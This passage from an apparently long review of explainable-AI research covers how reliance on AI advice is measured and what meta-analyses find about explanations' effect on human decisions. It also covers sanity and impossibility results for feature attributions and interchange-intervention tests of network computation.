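| Accuracy when the model is right in 120 of 200 | 66% | 63% |

The explanation now lowers users' accuracy by three percentage points. If the model is right in a fraction p of cases, the explanation changes accuracy by 0.05p − 0.15(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Real users might notice that the model had become worse and follow it less, so their accuracy could differ from the 63% calculated here. Still, the calculation shows that a gain measured at one level of model accuracy may not carry over to another.

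The scoring rule can change the conclusion about whether the explanation helps, even on the original cases. Suppose every AI mistake that people accept is a missed disease, and every correct AI answer they reject leads to an unnecessary test. The explanation then prevents 8 unnecessary tests but causes 6 more missed diseases. It does net harm if missing a disease is more than a third worse than ordering an unnecessary test, and most doctors would surely say it is.

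#### What people would have answered anyway

Accepting a wrong answer doesn't always mean relying on it, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, we can't infer reliance when someone's initial answer already matches the advice. Many researchers therefore record an initial answer and look only at cases where it differs from the model's. They report two rates:

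- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the model's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which people keep their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

In the example, suppose people deciding alone are right in 110 of the 160 cases that the model gets right and in 20 of the 40 that it gets wrong (65% overall), and that they never abandon an answer that the model agrees with. The explanation then raises relative AI reliance from 34 of 50 cases (68%) to 42 of 50 (84%), but cuts relative self-reliance from 12 of 20 (60%) to 6 of 20 (30%). A reader who saw only the figures for AI reliance would think the explanation was a great success.

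Initial answers also let researchers calculate the best score achievable by combining people's own predictions with the model's recommendations, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark. In the example, the person and the model disagree in 70 cases, and the model is right in 50 of them. Someone who knew only the two answers would do best to side with the model every time (assuming the odds are the same for "yes" and "no") and would score 80%. To beat the model, people need information that helps them identify the disagreements in which they are right, and an explanation is valuable for appropriate reliance if it provides that information.

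Papers do not always define these measures the same way. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers on which people also end up wrong. In the example, this share rises from 70% to 85%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts only cases where a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and divides by all initial disagreements. By that definition, the same decisions give 11% and 20%. Over-reliance figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

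Agreement with the model is a poor substitute for any of these rates. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people are always right if they overrule the AI exactly when it is wrong, but their accuracy falls to one-third if they overrule it only when it is right. Yet of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance, 8 also reported agreement, and 16 reported overall accuracy.

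### Easier tests, and what they miss

Measuring how well people decide takes time and suitable participants, so researchers often use easier measures. Some give people a proxy task that is simpler than the real job, such as predicting the model's answer. Others ask people whether they like, trust or understand the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts with their meal photographs. They compared explanations that showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar with explanations that listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 65 people used both kinds of explanation while judging the fat content themselves.

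| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI (proxy task) | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by (proxy task) | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by (real task) | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right (real task) | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong (real task) | 63% | 48% |

People performed equally well with photographs and ingredient lists in the proxy task, but in the real task the photographs made them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. Preferences were no more reliable. People who had used the explanations for real decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though the lists made them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. People who did the proxy task preferred the photographs, but a researcher who relied on that preference would have made the right choice only by luck.

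Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort. When they are judging meals, they can skip the explanation, and a list of ingredients may just make the AI look competent. In a further study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the photographs, which loosely fits this account. These results all come from one task with a simulated AI, so they show that proxies and ratings can mislead, but not how often.

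Ratings are least informative when participants aren't told what the explanation is for. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises evaluations that ask participants which explanation is "better" without giving them a goal. It accepts simplified tasks if each one tests what users need in the real setting. For decision support, it suggests testing whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain. This is closer to measuring appropriate reliance than asking people to predict the model's output, but the paper offers the suggestion as an untested speculation.

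#### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. This matters because people have to compare an explanation's stated reasons with what they already know to benefit from it. A crowd worker who can't make the comparison may show no benefit from a list of reasons that would help a clinician. Novices may also benefit more than experts would, since they have more to learn from any hint. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, which lets researchers control when it fails but may produce mistakes unlike those of a real model.

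Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so Johnson tries to avoid needing them by using a medical task that anyone can learn. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in block-shaped creatures from their "X-rays". They judged 40 images on their own, then judged the same images in a different order with advice from a real model, which was wrong on 12 of them. People in pilot studies did not notice the repetition, so Johnson could get initial answers without asking anyone to defend them. The drawback is that a person may change an answer between rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

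Johnson varied the stakes in the task. One group heard that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50. With higher stakes, people took longer but accepted more of the model's wrong diagnoses. Trust ratings did not reflect this change, and the median was 3.38 out of 5 in both groups. The study had only 52 participants and no explanations, and the effect on over-reliance was fairly small. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people with nothing at stake will treat advice as a clinician would.

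### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

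The true share is probably higher. A paper was counted among the 253 only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". The search phrases didn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. The total also includes papers that mention explainable AI without proposing a method to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten user studies, the share would only be 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. That survey is smaller, but it didn't depend on the same search phrases, so its figure is more believable for those conferences.

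The tests Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for. Some only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Suh and colleagues counted a paper among the 128 if people evaluated its method in any experiment, even if nobody used the explanation to make a decision.

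## What decision experiments have found, and why

Enough researchers have measured how well people decide with AI help for several teams to pool the results. The experiments score people in different ways, so the teams convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = (average score with help − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average person with help outscores about 69% of the comparison group. A g of 0.1 means 54%, which is barely better than no effect.

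### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 74 papers describing 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effects. Some later work refers to the same data as "74 studies", while the paper's abstract gives the number as 106.

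People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On average, leaving every decision to the better of the two would have produced better results.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, so success depended on knowing when to overrule the AI.

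Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was for that kind of item.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
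| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

If the person's mistakes and the AI's were independent, someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that limit with birds, but with reviews they did worse than if they had always agreed with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging which of the AI's answers to trust, and the rest of the evidence in this section mostly supports this.

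Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference in their analysis, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. But the analysis partly compares experiments that differ in much more than whether they included an explanation, so it could easily miss a small effect.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The overall pattern was the same, but this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The comparison with people working alone also combines the effect of the explanation with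 that of the advice.

### What an explanation adds to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares people who got advice and an explanation with people who got only the advice, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study used decisions that researchers could mark right or wrong, and assigned different people to different kinds of help.

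| Comparison | Analysis | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The same, generative AI only | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, generative AI only | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
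| Advice with explanation, against no help | Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice with explanation, against advice alone | Haag | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Advice with an explanation helps a good deal, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice. In an experiment on loan decisions described below, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

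Even this small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or drop many participants from the analysis. The 17 studies with low risk gave an effect of 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14), while the four with high risk gave 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no effect.

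Explanations probably made a consistently small difference in most of the tasks that researchers have tried. Five unusual results produced most of the variation in Haag's analysis. After Haag removed them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than chance would predict. Haag leans towards a different view, that the near-zero overall average hides large benefits in some settings and large harms in others, and stresses that the effect depends on circumstances.

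The kind of explanation mattered little too. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, and these differences could be due to chance.

### How people use the explanations

Haag's figures measure overall accuracy, which can stay the same while people accept more of the AI's mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found this in an experiment with 306 people recruited online. Participants used eleven facts, such as income and credit history, to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

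One group saw only the AI's advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details to see whether the advice would be different. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chat assistant. A fourth used a version of the chat that kept returning to the three facts the participant had called most important, so that people would compare their reasons with the AI's. In the fifth group, participants could type any question to an assistant running on the language model GPT-4.

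| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about own reasons | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant (p = 0.059), and no group did as well as the AI alone. But when the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer were much more likely to give it up in all four groups with explanations than in the group with advice alone. They kept it 11% of the time with the language-model chat, against 57% with advice alone. These percentages are rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, which gave each person at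 most three chances to reject wrong advice. The drop in self-reliance is still statistically significant for every kind of explanation.

The tests do not support the abstract's claim that the chat also gave people a better understanding of the AI. People who used the dashboard and people who used the scripted chats did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood it. He and colleagues also compared the facts that people called most important with a SHAP ranking, and the language-model group did worse than the other groups with explanations. This is an imperfect test of understanding because a SHAP ranking need not match what a model uses, as the example of the asthma patient's inhaler showed. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which made them trust the AI too much.

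Another possibility is that people hardly read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust and expected participants to read every explanation. They asked people to predict which of 15 students would drop out of university, based on the students' records. As in the loan experiment, participants first answered alone and then saw advice from an AI, which was right about 11 of the 15. Depending on their group, they saw the AI's reasons as coloured highlights in the student's record, as a bar chart, as text or not at all.

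In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the second step. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. They may just have seen no reason to read further, since the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and people spent only about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them.

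When the AI disagreed with people, text explanations were persuasive, especially for those with no experience of AI. They switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. People with experience of AI switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. The text therefore gave people without AI experience almost no help in telling good advice from bad.

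Spillner and colleagues describe these differences between groups but do not test them. They also added the texts and charts in a second round, using a different AI from the one used for the highlights and for the group with no explanations. We therefore can't be sure that the format made the text more persuasive. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between right and wrong advice, because the same people saw both.

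### Why an explanation alone can't reveal mistakes

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory that accounts for much of this. They distinguish three things a person might want to know about a case x:

- **The task boundary** is the line between cases where the right answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no". It is given by f(x), the right answer.
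- **The model's boundary** is the line the model draws between the same two answers. It is given by g(x), the model's answer.
- **The model's error** is z(x), which is 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise.

A developer who wants to describe the network needs to know what the model will answer, and a clinician deciding about a patient needs to know the right answer. Once she has seen the model's answer, knowing whether it is correct is just as useful to her. If the model answers "yes" and she knows that is wrong, the right answer must be "no".

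Explanation methods compute their output from the model and the case. Chen and colleagues write this as E = e(g), a function of g that does not involve f. They prove two results from it:

1. If people can't see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it, because the explanation and the answer both come from g.
2. If people can see the model's answer, an explanation tells them nothing more about the right answer or about whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

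The second result holds because the case and the model determine the explanation, so it would be the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The proof also assumes that the model gives the best answer it can, so the explanation contains no information that could improve that answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore does best by always following the model.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sports, but can't tell whether the association makes sense.

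#### What the doctor has to bring

In the asthma case, the doctor had to supply the fact about intensive care herself. She couldn't get it from a list of reasons, because the list would be the same if asthma really did protect people from pneumonia.

Chen and colleagues call such knowledge "intuition" and say it can work in two ways. The first is by judging relevance, or whether the model should use a fact at all. If a prediction that someone will reoffend depends on race, a judge has reason to doubt it. The second is by judging mechanism, or whether the fact moves the answer in the right direction. In the asthma case, the fact is relevant but pushes the score the wrong way. The doctor may already have known which way it should push, but without the list she might not have thought to apply that knowledge to this score.

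Guo and colleagues proved that explanations are useless to an ideal decision-maker. Chen and colleagues showed that, for a single decision, they are equally useless to someone who knows nothing about the task, so only people between these extremes can benefit. This may be why gains are rare in online experiments on unfamiliar tasks. People who tell fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy do barely better than chance, so they have little knowledge for an explanation to activate.

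Intuition can also be wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a real sign that a review was fake. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a review tend to leave out more specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted will probably think the model is relying on something silly, and may reject a correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's errors, such as how often it is right when it relies on that word. The model can't supply this information alone, because someone has to compare its answers with the truth. The printed warning about asthma in the clinician's specification is an example.

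#### A test of the role of intuition

Chen and colleagues tested part of the theory on 242 people recruited online, who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the eight profiles gave only an age and a level of education. The researchers made up the model's predictions and highlighted one of the two facts as the more important. For 106 participants, they relabelled the facts "feature A" and "feature B", so these participants could use little of what they already knew about income. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

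In the second group, 70 people believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model made a prediction they would expect, such as a high income for a young person with a master's degree, they agreed with it 91% of the time if it highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. The predictions were identical, so the explanation must have caused this difference. But the prediction had a much larger effect than the explanation. When the model predicted the opposite of what people expected, agreement fell to about 25%, whichever fact it highlighted.

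The experiment shows that people compare explanations with what they already believe. It measured only their agreement with invented predictions, so it doesn't show that this comparison improves their decisions.

The theory is limited in medicine because it treats the model's output as a plain "yes" or "no", while many models also give a probability. A doctor who would act on a 20% risk needs to know whether "no" means 2% or 40%, and an explanation that conveyed this could help even someone with no knowledge of the task. The doctor would still need to know that the model's probabilities are accurate, which only a comparison with real outcomes can establish.

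### Would better designs give better results?

Defenders of explanations can argue that these experiments gave explanations little chance to help, because the methods were generic, the sessions were short, and the participants had little reason to care. The evidence partly supports this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis were run. Typically, people did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

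The choice of participants may also matter. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did (p < 0.001), though the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of participant type. Generic methods might also fail, according to Haag, because an explanation has to suit the task. In Herm's 2023 study of medical images, explanations of why the model gave its answer took less effort and led to better performance than explanations of how the model works overall.

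In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on the AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. The theory of Chen and colleagues would predict this, because the tutorial gave people information about errors that they could not have got from the model's reasons.

Making people think harder has had mixed results. In 2021, Buçinca and two colleagues compared simple explanations with three designs meant to force people to think, one of which asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's. According to Spillner and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less. But in the loan experiment, everyone had to answer first, and explanations still led people to accept more bad advice. The chat that returned to people's own reasons did no better than the ordinary one.

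Forcing people to think first may also make them stubborn. In the dropout experiment, people who took longer to give their first answer were less likely to change it. So a drop in over-reliance may only mean that people resist all advice, good and bad.

#### Explanations with feedback

The most promising evidence for the defenders concerns outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared experiments with and without feedback, again measuring people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

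| | g (95% interval) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, all experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 272 |
| Feedback, all experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 98 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 24 |

When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so we can't yet say that the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The evidence that feedback helps when people have explanations is somewhat stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate its effect at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that it is above zero. In experiments without explanations, they found no clear effect of feedback.

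The theory of Chen and colleagues suggests why feedback and explanations might work together. An explanation shows which facts the model relied on, and feedback shows whether the model was right. Someone who sees both over many cases can learn that the model tends to go wrong when it relies on a particular fact. The proof that explanations reveal nothing about errors applies to a single case, so it doesn't rule out such learning.

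But the evidence is limited. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any feedback, and only four of those also gave explanations. The supplement's counts of effects from these ten papers add up to 68, not the 98 that Berger and colleagues report. More than half of the 68 come from one paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people classified beer and Amazon reviews and answered law school admission test questions. None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the experiments that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the 2024 analysis, the direction of the effect did not change. They agree that experiments that vary feedback directly are needed.

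In the asthma case, feedback could even do harm if it reported only who survived. Each time the doctor ignored a low risk score and intensive care saved the patient, the network would appear to have been right, and she might learn to trust scores she should reject. She would need feedback based on senior doctors' judgements instead, as in the clinician's specification.

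## Testing an explanation against the model's computation

A list of reasons can help a doctor make better decisions without accurately describing how the network works, so the developer in the hospital example has to check separately whether it does. She can change one thing, run the network again with everything else the same, and compare the results. Researchers have built a range of tests on this idea, from simple ones that change only the network's input to the most demanding, which change its internal states in the middle of a run.

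### Deleting the important features

If an attribution ranks features correctly, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change the model's output more than deleting others. To test this, a researcher might delete the five highest-ranked features, run the model and record the change, then repeat the process with five features picked at random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites two early procedures of this kind for image classifiers.

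Deletion would have exposed the faulty SHAP list for the hospital network, which gave the patient's inhaler −0.36 although the network ignores inhalers.

The test is less reliable when one feature can stand in for another. For example, a network might subtract 0.8 from the log odds if a record mentions asthma, an inhaler or both. If the record mentions both, deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the subtraction. Only deleting both raises the log odds by 0.8. Deleting one fact at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the network uses neither. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since a record with 20 facts has more than a million.

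The researcher also has to choose a value to replace each deleted feature. "No asthma" is an ordinary entry, but an age of zero turns an adult into a newborn. If the network's training data included no newborns, its output may change in ways unrelated to how it normally uses age. An average value is usually safer, though it can still conflict with the rest of the record. If deleting features does change the output, the researcher learns only that the output depends on them, not how the network combines them.

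### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran a more basic test of saliency maps, which colour the pixels of a picture by how much they supposedly mattered to a classifier. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers ought to change a map of what the network learned. The researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

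The plain gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed because its maps broke down along with the network. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the layers. It and a variant called Guided GradCAM gave the same maps however much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

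Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, gave a mixed result. After several of the model's layers were randomised, the bird in the test picture was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye would have passed the method. But the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, and with sign taken into account, the correlation between the two maps fell to about zero.

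In a second test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks, which memorised the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the methods that failed randomisation had performed well on other metrics, so a method that scores well on those metrics still needs this test.

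*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of that object because there is little else to outline. The researchers instead used pictures with several objects and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network. It did as well on this version of the test as the plain gradient. A method's failure on one set of pictures therefore doesn't prove that it ignores the model everywhere.

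Passing a randomisation test proves even less, because the test can only rule methods out. A program that explained nothing would still pass if it scrambled the pixels according to the network's weights, since its picture would change whenever the weights changed.

### Impossibility results for attributions

An attribution can depend on the model and still fail to answer the developer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output:

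Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their users often see as an advantage.

The problem arises even if a network predicts risk from temperature alone. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the patient's score minus the average score, so a patient with an average score gets an attribution of 0. But near her current temperature, her score might rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat as temperature increases. The attribution measures how far her score is from the average, whereas the developer wanted to know how her score would change if her temperature changed.

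Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Pick any way that a model might respond to small changes in a feature, and any attribution value. A flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. It follows that no rule for reading these attributions can reliably tell a model that rises with the feature from one that falls:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour across all models that have it, and specificity is its lowest chance of ruling the behaviour out across all models that lack it. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so their sum is 1.

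The theorem covers ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It applies to features that take many values, such as age or temperature, but not to yes-or-no features such as asthma. Because the theorem describes the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables of data, plain gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near a given case could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

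The paper recommends querying the model directly, by varying the feature over the range of interest and recording the output. The developer's specification already named a script that does this as the baseline to beat. The paper also cites a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials where direct querying would have mattered. Researchers in that study took Shapley values close to zero (the kind of number SHAP produces) as evidence that a rule had no effect on the survival result. The theorem doesn't allow that inference, but recomputing the result without the rule would test whether the rule had an effect.

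*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for features that rise and fall together. Asthma and inhalers in the hospital records are an extreme case. One network might learn to use asthma and another to use the inhaler, and the two would make identical predictions. A ranking that puts these features in the same order for both networks must be wrong about one of them, so a ranking that is right about both has to leave the two features unranked. A ranking therefore can't be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features, all at once. This matters to anyone who wants to say which features predict death in general, but a developer who is responsible for one particular network can give up stability across networks and lose little.

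### Swapping states between inputs

Even a perfect list of the inputs that a network's output depends on doesn't show the steps between them. For example, when a network adds three numbers, its output depends equally on all three, whichever two it adds first. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a test that can distinguish between the possible orders of addition.

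Hypothesis A is that the network first computes the sum of the first two numbers, stores it somewhere in its activations, and then adds the third. Hypothesis B is that it first computes the sum of the last two. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and saves the activations where the sum of the first two numbers is supposed to be stored. She then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations at the same location with the saved ones, and lets the network finish.

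Without the swap, the network would output 6. If A is right, the pasted state holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the 3 from the base input, and the output is 12. If B is right, the pasted state holds 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the 1, and the output is 13.

Researchers have to choose the inputs carefully because the two hypotheses can predict the same output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6), for which both hypotheses predict 12. The predictions match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, this happens in about 7% of all possible base-source pairs, so even a network that follows A perfectly will match B that often.

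Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the patched output matches the prediction:

IIA = matching pairs / pairs tested

Here are four invented trials:

| Base | Source | A predicts | B predicts | Patched output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 3) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| (0, 4, 1) | (3, 3, 9) | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| (6, 1, 5) | (2, 8, 4) | 15 | 18 | 16 |

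Hypothesis A scores 75% and B scores 0. Since the last output matches neither, A is at best an approximation.

A high score is weak evidence if the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone claims only that a location holds the total of all three numbers. Pasting in everything the network needs for its answer will reproduce the source's answer, 16 in the first trial. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition example in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using GPT-2 small, an early language model they had further trained to add perfectly. The "total" hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything.

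The other hypotheses were more informative. In the early layers, each number had its own location, and by the last layer only the total remained. In the layers between, A was more accurate than B, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. But A was still only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network holds different quantities for different inputs. They combine several hypotheses so that each covers the inputs it fits, but making the combination more accurate leaves more inputs unexplained.

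Interchange interventions give stronger evidence than a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which a probe finds information that does not affect the output. They also used interventions to compare two networks on a hard test of logical inference. The network that got 88% of the answers right partly followed the tree-shaped procedure that had generated the labels, while the one that got 46% right showed no sign of following it.

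A network's good answers alone don't show that a hypothesis about its computation is correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which further training raises a hypothesis's accuracy to 100% without changing the network's behaviour.

Under hypothesis A, some swaps should not change the output. For example, (1, 2) and (0, 3) should produce the same stored state because both add up to 3, so copying that state from (0, 3, 8) into (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6. If the output changes, the location holds something besides the sum. Barez and colleagues describe a test based on this principle called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

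### Scoring a circuit

A language model does many things at once, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for its circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the minimal set of components and connections responsible for a task. Researchers who propose a circuit have to test whether it fits that definition.

Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by a margin of 4.0, and someone proposes a circuit of ten components.

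| Property | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the circuit behaves like the whole model | Replace the activations of everything outside the circuit | The margin is 3.2, so the circuit keeps 80% |
| Completeness: nothing outside the circuit contributes | Replace the activations of the circuit itself | The margin is 1.0, so other components still produce 25% |
| Minimality: the circuit has no spare parts | Remove components singly and in groups | Removing two components changes nothing, so eight would do |

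Circuits often fail the completeness test because the model has backup components. In the circuit of more than two dozen attention heads for a grammatical task, researchers found that removing the main heads makes spare ones take over. Removing components one at a time can also mislead, because each of two redundant components looks dispensable while the other remains.

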